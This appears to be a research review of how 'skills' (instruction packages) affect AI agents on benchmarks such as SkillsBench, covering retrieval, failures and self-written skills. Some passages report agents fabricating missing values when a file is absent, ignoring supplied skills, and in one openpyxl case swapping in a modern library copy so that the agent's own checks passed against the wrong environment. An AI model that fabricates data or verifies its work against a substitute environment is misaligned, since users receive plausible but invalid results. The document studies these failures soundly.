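A working example can be enough when the agent understands the task but not the library. In SkillsBench's first release, no model completed a task that required Excel pivot tables. Agents loaded the data correctly, but in one case the agent then rearranged it by hand instead of creating a pivot table. With instructions for openpyxl, a library that reads and writes Excel files, the success rate rose to 85.7%.

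Naming a tool without explaining how to use it can cause errors. *ScienceAgentBench* gave agents short notes from experts, which often named a specialist library. With the notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs ran on 86.3% of tasks, down from 92.2%, because agents switched from basic libraries they knew to the recommended ones, then used functions incorrectly or called ones that didn't exist. The success rate still rose slightly, from 32.4% to 34.3%. Some of the programs that ran without the notes had produced nothing useful, such as an empty figure, so a crash wasn't always a worse result. A tested helper function would prevent the incorrect calls, as long as it covered the operation.

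Installation causes errors too. ScienceAgentBench examined 50 failures from each of two agents and traced ten of one agent's and nine of the other's to software that wasn't set up correctly. Agents often responded by avoiding the specialist library. A container with the right versions would prevent these setup errors more reliably than an instruction to install them.

### Formats, corrupted numbers and skipped steps

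Formatting errors are the easiest to prevent, because one sentence or a declared input format is often enough. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscopy tool that accepts an image's magnification only under the name `mag_label`. A call that uses `magnification` fails before any analysis starts, and the skill lists the accepted names. But the tool checks only the form of the call, so it would accept an incorrect magnification entered as `mag_label`.

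A model can change numbers when it retypes them, such as when it copies out a covariance matrix for an optimiser. Passing the data directly to a function prevents this. Software can also corrupt data. Kassis and colleagues mention spreadsheets that convert gene names into other values, an error that has reached published papers. An instruction to import the gene-name columns as text would prevent it.

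Invented data are harder to prevent. A function can stop when a file is missing, but the agent may then write a program that makes up the missing values. Models tend to work around failures, and the workaround may be plausible but wrong, so Adamidis and colleagues use the skill to specify what the agent should do after each kind of failure.

Skipped steps cause many incomplete answers. In a SkillsBench task about the effect of investment on Georgia's economy, one agent built a workbook that passed six of nine tests but left out the employment data, a filtering step and the depreciation rate. Instructions that list every step should help, and incomplete answers fell by 36% when agents had skills. A single function that runs all the steps is safer, but only if the agent calls it. Li and colleagues observed that Codex often acknowledged a skill and then wrote its own solution.

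### The photoluminescence study

Adamidis and colleagues tested how much an analysis changes when an agent writes new code each time. A photoluminescence spectrum records the light that a material gives off after a laser excites it. Physicists repeat the measurement at different laser powers and fit the peak's intensity I to

I = aPᵇ

where P is the laser power and a and b are constants. The exponent b shows how quickly the emission grows with power. If b is 1, doubling the power doubles the intensity.

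The team's platform, FORTHought, contains 22 functions that carry out one doctoral researcher's procedure. The model chooses a function and its settings, and the function does the analysis. The team compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote their own code. Each platform received the same data file and plain-language prompt, which asked for fits at every laser power, the peak's intensity and position, and the final power-law fit. The team ran the prompt four times on each platform without changing anything.

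| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs counted as valid | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent b | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | about 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of b | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | – |
| Largest spread in intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time (min:s) | 0:34 | 4:21 | 5:15 | 1:50 |

FORTHought's results were identical for practical purposes. Two of its four output files matched exactly, and a third differed in the fifth decimal place of one number.

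GPT-5.5 found one emission peak in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background differently from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always found one peak, but in most runs it chose the wrong one, and it never fitted the same range of wavelengths twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a unit conversion in every run and fitted the wrong part of the spectrum. Its curves explained about 0.5% of the variation in the data.

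All of Claude's exponents lie within the uncertainty of FORTHought's own fit (±0.027), but GPT-5.5's exponents differ by up to 0.101, which could change a physicist's conclusion.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed code. FORTHought's functions contain the researcher's choices about curve shape, wavelength range and noise removal, while the general prompt given to the other platforms left those choices open. A fairer test would give GPT-5.5 the same choices as a written skill and let it write its own code. The variation might then shrink considerably. Reusing the program from one run would also give repeatable results without a specially built tool. The study covers only one dataset, so it can't show how often such variation occurs in other laboratories.

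### Why identical results can still be wrong

Repeatable results can come from a bad method as well as a good one. Gemini's exponents were close to 0.24 in all four runs, because it made the same unit error every time. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a method into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Using the same code every time reduces the variance to zero, provided the model also chooses the same settings. It doesn't change the bias, which is how far the method's average answer is from the right one.

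The first version of FORTHought would have repeated its mistakes on every run. After building it, the team asked the researcher 30 questions about how she works, and seven of her answers contradicted the tool. For example, it fitted a Lorentzian curve where she used a Voigt curve, which suits noisy peaks better, and it rejected fits that she would have accepted.

After the corrections, the tool's exponent matched her manual result to within 0.02, which shows that the tool reproduces her method. Judging whether the method itself is right requires considering the physics and checking against other methods. The team made one such check by fitting a different curve over a different range and obtained an exponent of 1.036.

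Claude's exponents were close to FORTHought's even though most of its runs measured the wrong peak, so someone who compared only the exponents would have missed the error.

Fixed code still has an advantage, because a repeatable error is easier to find and needs correcting only once. If an agent writes a new program for every dataset, a colleague who checks one program learns little about the next.

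### Faulty interpretation

An agent can calculate everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Kassis and colleagues cite a study, mostly by the same team, in which overclaiming was the most common fault of agents working on real research requests. A skill can require the agent to state which caveats apply, and some of their skills do this for significance tests and uncertainty.

The measured benefit of such instructions is small so far. In FinSkillBench, the corrected gain on identifying a portfolio's main risks was 0.079. Code can warn that a fit is poor or a sample is too small, but the agent still has to decide how the warning affects the conclusion.

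### SkillsBench's worst results

In SkillsBench's first release, agents scored lower with skills than without them on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 percentage points, on taxonomy-tree-merge, in which the agent must combine the product categories of several online shops. The next largest drops were 14.3 points on a power-grid problem, 12.9 on finding the causes of unusual sales, and 11.4 on detecting a planet around another star.

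The 39.3-point drop is doubtful. Li and colleagues also list taxonomy-tree-merge among the tasks that no model solved in any condition, and if that is right, its score was 0% without the skill and could not have fallen. They report that the task consistently ran out of time with every model. If the drop is real, the list is wrong, and the skill may have led agents to a method too slow to finish. Some runs also seem to be missing, because with the planned 35 runs per condition the difference would have to be a multiple of about 2.9 points, which 39.3 is not.

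The current version has no drop of that size. Its two largest losses, out of 13, are only four runs each, on scheduling exams and on writing rules to detect stolen data.

Li and colleagues compared records of runs with and without skills and found three recurring problems. The skill led the agent to use an unnecessarily heavy procedure, to give up a better method it would have chosen unaided, or to rely on a solver it couldn't debug. Skills could plausibly do harm in these ways, but reading failed runs can't show that the skill made failure more likely. With differences this small, some of the losses are probably due to chance.

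### The design of *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for more failures. They started with 84 tasks from SkillsBench and 490 from SWE-Skills-Bench. For each task, they added up to five public skills with descriptions similar to the original skill's. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the tasks in the OpenCode harness. The task, files and tests stayed the same, and only the available skill varied.

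A task with six skills allows six comparisons with the agent working alone and 30 between one skill and another. For 574 tasks, this gives 574 × 36 = 20,664 possible comparisons. The team looked for two patterns:

- A functional failure: the run with the skill fails, but a run with no skill or with a different one succeeds.
- An efficiency regression: both runs succeed, but the run with the skill uses more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubles.

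The runs produced 665 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear cases and likely faults in the tests, then read the remaining records and agreed on one cause for each. This left 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions.

| Functional failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Required element done wrongly | 46 |
| Required element left out | 36 |
| Too much procedure to finish the work | 4 |
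| Output in the wrong place | 24 |
| Wrong or broken software environment | 13 |
| Skill outside its proper scope | 2 |

Most of these skills were on the right topic. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to give net exports as a percentage of GDP but wrote a plain ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. In another, the agent had to make several settings of a question-answering program adjustable, including those of its language model. The skill's example showed the search settings but not the model settings, so the agent left them out too.

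The low count for skills outside their scope partly results from the study's design. The team added only skills with similar descriptions, and the agent could decline to load them. Poorly matched skills may do more harm when an agent searches a large library.

Only 38 of the 125 cases compare a skill with the agent working alone, so only those can show that a skill was worse than none. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and succeeded with another. When the same failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues kept the no-skill one, so the agent presumably failed without a skill in most of the 87 cases too. These 87 cases are useful for choosing between skills but don't establish that a skill did harm.

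Some of these failures may also be due to chance. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a skill, about a quarter of paired runs will show it failing with the skill and succeeding without it. Reading the records reduces the risk of blaming the skill for a chance failure, but measuring that risk would take repeated runs. The counts also aren't failure rates, because the team selected cases in which a skill did harm and left out those in which one helped.

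The efficiency regressions have different causes:

| Cause of the extra cost | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too much testing and checking | 67 |
| Unnecessarily heavy method | 30 |
| Too much exploration before starting | 17 |
| Long skill text in the context window | 43 |
| Additional reference files | 3 |
| Repairing software dependencies | 22 |

Long instructions therefore add overhead more often through the work they lead the agent to do than through their length. But the definition includes only pairs in which both runs succeeded, so the table omits any pair in which a check turned a failure into a success. This makes extra checking look wasteful.

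### One failed run, step by step

The most detailed example in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* again involves openpyxl, but here the agent has to add a file to the library's own code.

1. The task requires a new module, `openpyxl/utils/report_engine.py`, inside the supplied repository.
2. The repository contains an old version of openpyxl. One file imports `Mapping` from `collections`, which recent versions of Python don't allow.
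3. The agent with the skill decides that the old version is incompatible and installs a modern copy with `pip install openpyxl`.
4. It moves to a temporary folder and removes the repository from the list of places where Python looks for code. Its own checks now use the modern copy.
5. The verifier imports the new module from the repository and tests whether it can produce a valid Excel file. The run fails.
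6. In the successful comparison run, the agent instead corrects the old import in `openpyxl/formatting/rules.py`. The repository then works, and the run passes.

The new module may have been good, but the agent tested it in a different environment from the one that mattered. Dong and colleagues conclude that the skill indirectly led the agent to use the wrong environment. However, the published example doesn't identify an instruction that did so, and an agent without a skill could easily make the same decision. There is therefore stronger evidence that the environment caused the failure than that the skill did.

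### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Dong and colleagues tested only a diagnostic tool, SkillTriage. It gives GPT-5.5 the records of a failed or inefficient run and its comparison run, extracts the main differences and assigns a cause. The tool processes each case three times and takes the majority answer. For functional failures, it chose the same broad category as the researchers in 117 of 125 cases (94%) and the same detailed cause in 111 (89%). For efficiency regressions, it matched their broad category in 145 of 182 cases (80%) and their detailed cause in 132 (73%).

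SkillTriage does better than always guessing the most common broad category, which would score 69% on functional failures and 63% on efficiency regressions. But the researchers had already attributed every test case to a skill, and they had used the same cases to define the categories. The test doesn't show whether SkillTriage can recognise a failure unrelated to the skill, or flag a harmful skill before it causes a failure.

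The preventive measures remain proposals. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing a skill with the task's requirements before loading it, and protecting the specified file paths and software versions from changes. They also suggest moving long examples out of the main instructions and limiting checks according to the risk and the remaining budget. Li and colleagues propose that every skill include its expected cost, the cases it doesn't cover and a simpler fallback method.

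Protecting file paths and software versions seems the easiest to test. A harness could block or flag changes to them, and researchers could count how many of the 37 failures from misplaced files and environment problems disappear. The fallback method needs more care, because an agent that can choose a simpler procedure may also choose it when the full one is necessary.

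## Can an agent find the right skill by itself?

Agents can only partly find the right skills by themselves. When three agents had to search a library of about 34,000 skills, they kept about half of the gain that curated skills bring when supplied directly. When the library held no skills written for the tasks, they kept almost none of it. Agents do much better when a separate step picks the skills before work starts, because they often fail to open skills they could have recognised.

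### Five steps and how each can fail

| Step | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing that help is needed | The agent starts work without looking for a skill, or opens one it doesn't need |
| Searching | The right skill isn't among the results |
| Choosing | The agent picks a skill on the right topic that doesn't do what the task requires |
| Loading | The agent plans to use a skill but never opens it |
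| Following | The agent opens the skill, then skips or replaces its steps |

Zhou and colleagues distinguish retrieval, which is narrowing a large library to a few candidates, from selection, which is choosing the ones to use. Good retrieval doesn't help if the agent ignores the skills it retrieves.

It is hard for an agent to notice when it needs a skill, because it has to judge its own limits. Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, tested whether agents can do this on 5,400 tasks with a library of 26,262 skills. Agents loaded skills about as often when the search had missed the right one as when it had found it. They were also no more likely to load a skill for a task they couldn't solve alone. Loading an unnecessary skill usually does little harm. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) found, in tests on 199 tasks, that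 relevant but second-best skills mostly left the answer unchanged and added cost, though a minority turned a right answer into a wrong one.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents opened the relevant skill and whether they followed it, using eight models and 177 tasks. GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Among runs that opened the skill, the best average score for carrying out its prescribed steps was only 64%. The team had removed steps that a strong model would take anyway, so this score mainly reflects how well agents followed instructions they could learn only from the skill.

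### From supplied skills to a library of 34,000

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under progressively harder conditions. The team collected 34,198 openly licensed skills from public repositories. Three models, each in a different harness, attempted 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each of six settings. When the agents searched the collection, they kept the five best results.

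| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a library that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a library without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
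| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

(The paper's text doesn't give Kimi K2.5's score with distracting skills.)

Claude's score fell at every stage. It lost 4.2 points when it could choose whether to open the skills, and another 7.7 when distracting skills brought the total to five. The share of its runs that opened every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%. The distracting skills came from a search for the task, so they were probably on similar topics and easy to mistake for the right ones.

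The other models followed the pattern less closely. Telling Kimi to open every skill made almost no difference, perhaps because it already opened at least one in 86% of runs. Qwen did slightly better with the distractors than without them.

Without the curated skills in the library, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs and scored 3.0 points above its baseline. Kimi and Qwen scored below their baselines by five and two runs out of 252, so chance could easily explain both drops. Liu, Ji and colleagues take the drops as a sign that irrelevant skills misled the models, which is also possible.

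### Why agents leave useful skills unopened

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 82 SkillsBench tasks, with the right skills installed alongside up to 10,000 irrelevant ones. In the ordinary setup, the agent saw the whole catalogue and chose skills as it worked. In the alternative, a language model chose the skills in a separate step beforehand. It wrote several search queries, a program collected the matches, and the model picked at most five of them.

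| Irrelevant skills added | Right skills opened | Runs that opened none | Tasks solved, ordinary setup | Tasks solved, separate selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | – | – | – | 50.4% |

The first two columns show results for the ordinary setup. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, so these scores are higher than the pass rates averaged across runs.

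The agents mostly opened fewer skills, and rarely opened a wrong skill in place of the right one. When the same models were given the full catalogue of 1,000 extra skills and only had to choose, they picked 73.9% of the right ones. They could recognise the right skills but overlooked them when they also had to plan and do the task. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills for a cruise-control task, but it opened only the first and failed the task.

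To find the cause, the team replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On ten tasks, agents then opened 63.9% of the right skills, up from 18.6%, so the catalogue's length alone doesn't explain the problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang conclude that the meaning of the other descriptions interferes. But the placeholders made the right skills much easier to spot, because they were the only readable entries. Telling agents to first plan their use of skills raised the share to 44.6%.

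This failure can be hard to see in task scores. In a check on 37 tasks, adding 1,000 skills cut the share of the right skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The long catalogue also raised the average run for the open-weight models from about 0.5 million tokens to almost 2 million, and separate selection brought that back to 0.55 million.

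### How much does the search method matter?

Liu, Ji and colleagues compared ways of searching their library with Claude Opus 4.6. Keyword search matches words, while semantic search compares numerical representations of meaning.

| Search method | Share of curated skills in the top five |
|---|---|
| One semantic search using the task description | 47.0% |
| Agent writes its own keyword searches | 26.6% |
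| Agent writes its own semantic searches | 63.1% |
| Agent combines both | 63.5% |
| Agent combines both and also searches the skills' full text | 65.5% |

Letting the agent revise its searches improved the score by 16 points, but even the best method missed a third of the curated skills. The measure is strict because an equally good alternative counts as a miss.

Finding more of these skills doesn't necessarily mean solving more tasks. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-397B on 89 SkillsBench tasks with the same library. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 35.2% without skills and 42.0% with plain keyword search. It reached 44.2% both with a reconstruction of Liu and Ji's full procedure, in which a language model searches and then rewrites the skills, and with a small ranking model that runs on an ordinary processor. Running the agent without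 skills cost $27.41 for the 89 tasks. The small model added less than 50 cents to that, while the full procedure cost $51.30. Each method had only one attempt per task, so the scores are too close to rank.

One reason is that the agent took the first result on about 65% of tasks, so a right skill in fourth place often went unused. Of the ranking programs tested, a commercial one put a right skill in the top five most often, on 72% of tasks. But the agent scored slightly lower on those tasks than on the rest. (The two groups contain different tasks, so their difficulty may explain some of this.)

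A search can also miss a skill that the task needs but its description doesn't include, such as one for preparing an input file. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records which skills depend on one another and retrieves them together. With GPT-5.2 Codex, it scored 7.0 points higher on SkillsBench than loading the whole library and used 57% fewer tokens.

### SkillCenter's four conditions

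*SkillCenter* (Sha et al.) presents a library of 216,938 skills and tests when it helps. It compares agents given no skill, three irrelevant skills as a placebo, three skills found by keyword search, or the one skill the task needs. Any difference in results between the placebo and the search comes from the content of the skills found, and the result with the needed skill shows what a perfect search could achieve.

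The first three conditions use ordinary programming and data tasks. Two further task sets add the needed skill. One has 260 tasks that each depend on an invented rule, such as a made-up checksum, and the other has 18 tasks that ask for details of published studies, such as the exact dose of a reagent.

| Model | Ordinary: no skill | Ordinary: placebo | Ordinary: keyword search | Invented rules: needed skill | Study details: needed skill |
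|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 93% | 92% | 99% | 61% |

On ordinary tasks, the models had little room to improve, and the skills found by search never beat the placebo. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's decline was statistically significant. Most of that decline also appeared with the placebo, so the extra text itself probably did more harm than the advice in it.

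On the other two sets, every model scored 0% unless it was given the needed skill. This was inevitable for the invented rules because the library didn't contain them. The library did contain the right skill for the study details, but the search covered only titles and subject areas, and it returned unrelated material such as a TensorFlow recipe.

This is clear evidence that the search failed. It is weaker evidence about the value of skills, because the tasks ask for facts written in the skill, and SkillsBench would ban such skills as leaks. The models also had to answer in one go and couldn't search again.

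### Skills that help one agent and hurt another

Even the right skill may not suit every agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, by Cheng and colleagues, combined three models with three harnesses and tested all nine pairs on 87 SkillsBench tasks. The prompt told agents to use the supplied skills. Each cell gives the pass rate without skills and then with them:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
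|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.5% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

All nine pairs gained overall, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised at least one pair's score and lowered another's.

That percentage is weak evidence that skills suit some agents and not others, because each pair ran a task only three times per condition. If a skill had no effect and every pair succeeded half the time, chance alone would produce at least one gain and one loss among the nine pairs about 95% of the time. With a 10% success rate, this would happen about 75% of the time.

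The records of individual runs give better support. On an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact optimisation method. In one run, the agent set the problem up incorrectly and spent the remaining time debugging it. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, in one case by switching to a simpler method when its solver stopped.

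### Ranking skills by the operations they support

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether published skills could replace the benchmark's own. For the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, they searched 37,596 marketplace skills, excluding exact copies of the benchmark's skill. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the results by relevance, and agents tried each of the top five separately.

A skill can match a task's topic but leave out most of the work. For a task on harmonising laboratory measurements, the top search result was a medical unit converter that needed the original units as input. The agent had to work out those units and remove incomplete records. The second result, a skill for cleaning clinical data, covered more of this work.

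The team therefore listed the operations that each task requires and had Claude judge how well each skill supported them. The score is

match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

where N is the number of required operations, F and P are the numbers that the skill supports fully and partly, and C is the number for which its procedure conflicts with the task. A skill that fully supports two of five operations and partly supports two more scores 0.6. One that fully supports two and conflicts with one scores 0.2.

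| Agent | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top skill by relevance | Top skill by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

Ranking by operations raised the pass rate by 4.35 percentage points for the first two agents (three more successes each in 69 runs) and by 5.80 points for the third (four more). The idea is sensible, but it needs a test on new tasks because the team devised the method after seeing results on these ones.

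### Adapting skills to the task

An agent can also rewrite the skills it finds. In the 34,000-skill study, the agent read the retrieved skills, made a trial attempt at the task, and judged its own result without seeing the verifier. It then combined the useful parts into new skills for the real attempt. The team tested this on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that has no curated skills. Each cell gives the score with retrieved skills and then with adapted ones:

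| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SkillsBench, curated skills in library | SkillsBench, curated skills removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 40.1% → 48.2% | 38.4% → 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.6% → 56.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 19.8% → 23.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.2% → 49.1% | 26.7% → 30.8% | 19.7% → 21.5% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, retrieval and adaptation together raised Claude's score by 7.8 points, from 57.7% without skills. In one example, Claude found two partly useful skills for splitting a neural network across processors but opened only one. Adaptation combined the relevant parts of both into a single skill, and the solution passed.

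The trial attempt gives the agent extra practice as well as better skills, and the study didn't test practice without retrieved skills. Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, at least on SkillsBench, since adaptation did little for Claude when the library lacked the curated skills (last column). Liu, Ji and colleagues describe adaptation as a multiplier of existing quality, but Kimi's 6.8-point loss with the curated skills in the library doesn't fit that description. Kimi may have misjudged which parts were useful, because it had no reliable way to check its trial solution.

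Rewriting each skill in advance, without seeing the task, takes less work because others can reuse the result. It raised Claude's score by about two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on SkillsBench when the library included the curated skills, but lowered the SkillsBench score by one point when the library lacked them.

### Organising several skills

Some tasks need several skills, and an agent that finds them all must still work out how to combine them. Cheng and colleagues compared four kinds of instruction on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. Agents received either a general request to use the skills, an order in which to use them, a plan with a goal for each stage, or a map of the files each step needs and produces.

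| Agent | No skills | General request | Order | Stage plan | File map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 52.9% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

The file map beat the general request by 6.5 to 11.4 points. Its advantage over the stage plan is less certain. With GPT-5.5, the map led to four more successes than the stage plan in 123 runs, and three of those came from one task, extracting dates and totals from photographed receipts. For that task, the map required the agent to save the recognised text before filling in a spreadsheet, so the agent could return to that text and correct its mistakes.

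The researchers wrote all these instructions by hand, so the results show the value of a good plan but not whether agents can produce one themselves.

### How much of the curated gain survives?

The table compares the gain from supplied skills with the gain when nobody picks them, averaged over the three agents in each study:

| Study and method | Benchmark's skills in the library? | Gain when supplied (points) | Gain when found (points) | Share kept |
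|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ji and colleagues: agent searches | Yes | 14.7 | 7.5 | 51% |
| Liu, Ji and colleagues: agent searches | No | 14.7 | 0.1 | under 1% |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang: agent reads catalogue, 1,000 extra skills | Yes | 22.4 | 9.4 | 42% |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang: separate selection, 10,000 extra skills | Yes | 22.4 | 21.2 | 95% |
| Cheng and colleagues: ranking by relevance | No | 10.1 | 4.8 | 48% |
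| Cheng and colleagues: ranking by operations | No | 10.1 | 9.7 | 95% |

The best estimate is that an agent searching a library that contains the right skills gets about half the gain it would get if those skills were supplied. The most direct evidence is the 34,000-skill study, whose 14.7-point gain from supplied skills is close to the 16.6 points in the current SkillsBench. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B gained 5.7 to 9.0 points with the same library, similar to its 6.2-point gain in the original study.

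The models vary widely around this average. Kimi kept 68% of its gain, Qwen 56% and Claude 30%. Claude also opened skills least often, in 44% of runs compared with 70% for Kimi and 66% for Qwen, so a model that loads skills more often might keep more of its gain. Adapting the skills raises the average share to 64%, despite Kimi's loss.

The two 95% figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Liu, Chen and Zhang counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, and they drew their irrelevant skills at random, which makes the right ones easier to pick out. Cheng and colleagues told agents to use the skill and tuned their ranking on the same tasks. Still, separate selection clearly helped when there were 1,000 extra skills. Agents solved 52.8% of tasks with it, compared with 38.6% in the ordinary setup.

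When nobody has written a skill for that kind of task, estimates of the gain range from almost none to about half. The higher estimate comes from only 23 tasks, and the marketplace may have contained edited copies of the benchmark's skills, because the team excluded only exact copies. SkillBuffBench's library condition should eventually allow a more direct comparison.

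## Can an agent write its own skills?

Agents can write skills that improve their work, but mostly after learning something new, such as why an attempt failed or what a software manual recommends. When a model writes a skill from memory alone, its score barely changes in most evaluations. This difference explains most of the conflicting results, though one benchmark, SkillLearnBench, doesn't fully fit the pattern. In nearly every success, people had provided the correct answers, the tests or the documentation.

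A skill written from memory could still work as a reminder, as the public skill for the Viper library did in SWE-Skills-Bench. But to write one, an agent would have to know in advance which part of its knowledge it would otherwise fail to use.

### Skills written from memory

In SkillsBench's first release, agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents without skills. Li and colleagues found that some agents recognised that they needed specialist knowledge but wrote vague instructions, such as to process the data with the pandas library, without naming the functions to call. They also found that on tasks that depend heavily on specialist knowledge, such as those in manufacturing and finance, agents often didn't notice that they needed it and relied on general methods.

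Newer models do little better. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, had three agents write a skill for each of 207 tasks before attempting any of them. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved without a skill and then with the self-written one:

| Agent | SkillsBench (87 tasks) | SkillLearnBench (50) | SWE-Skills-Bench, hard subset (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 39 → 35 | 19 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
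| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32 → 34 | 14 → 16 | 39 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands | 35 → 30 | 9 → 13 | 29 → 28 |

Together, the agents solved 246 of 621 tasks without skills and 251 with them, a gain of less than one percentage point. On SkillsBench alone, they solved seven fewer tasks with skills than without.

In FinSkillBench, the set of investment tasks with computed answers, self-written skills raised the average score by 0.005 and used about twice as many tokens. In the follow-up with four models, self-written documents raised the score by 0.039, but human-written ones scored another 0.066 higher, so the models' own documents produced a little over a third of the gain from human-written ones.

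*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* tested broader skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one each for data cleaning, database querying, statistical analysis and reporting. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, answering each in a single reply without tools. They solved 68.3% without a skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with irrelevant text of equal length. Removing the skill's worked examples, its reference notes or both made no reliable difference.

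The 95% confidence interval for the full skill's effect runs from −3.8 to +2.0 points, which rules out a large average benefit. But models almost always solved or almost always failed 39 of the 56 tasks, which left little room for any skill to change the results. The study also had no human-written skill for comparison. Gemini could research each field before writing, so these skills didn't come purely from memory. Access to new information evidently isn't enough if the skill's author doesn't know what the tasks will require.

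The largest drop, from 57.1% to 50.8%, was in data cleaning, where general advice sometimes contradicted the task. One task asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median, but the skill's notes recommended copying the previous value, and the model followed them. Telling models to put the task first fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which the skill had turned a success into a failure, but it made 12 other cases worse.

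### SkillLearnBench

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains with *SkillLearnBench*. The benchmark has 20 tasks, each in several versions, for a total of 100 versions. Six models wrote skills after seeing the instruction and one version of each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skills on all the versions.

| Method | Information for the skill's author | Average success |
|---|---|---|
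| No skill | – | 10.2% |
| One-shot | The task and one version of it | 30.4% |
| Self feedback | The same, plus the record of its own attempt | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | The same, plus hints from a simulated teacher who has the human-written skills | 27.5% |
| Skill Creator | The task, plus Anthropic's procedure for writing skills | 27.3% |
| Human-written skills | – | 74.5% |

In the one-shot setting, success rose by 20 points even though the skill's author received no feedback and no answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents need new information.

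The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that a fixed agent solved in at most five of ten attempts without a skill, and that an agent could solve with the human-written one, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the test by Tan and colleagues, three other agents solved 28% of a 50-task subset without skills and 33% with self-written ones, so the 20-point gain seems to depend heavily on the agent that used the skills. Having a plan may also have helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 finish within its 100-turn limit, since it used 727,000 tokens per run without a skill and 461,000 with a one-shot skill.

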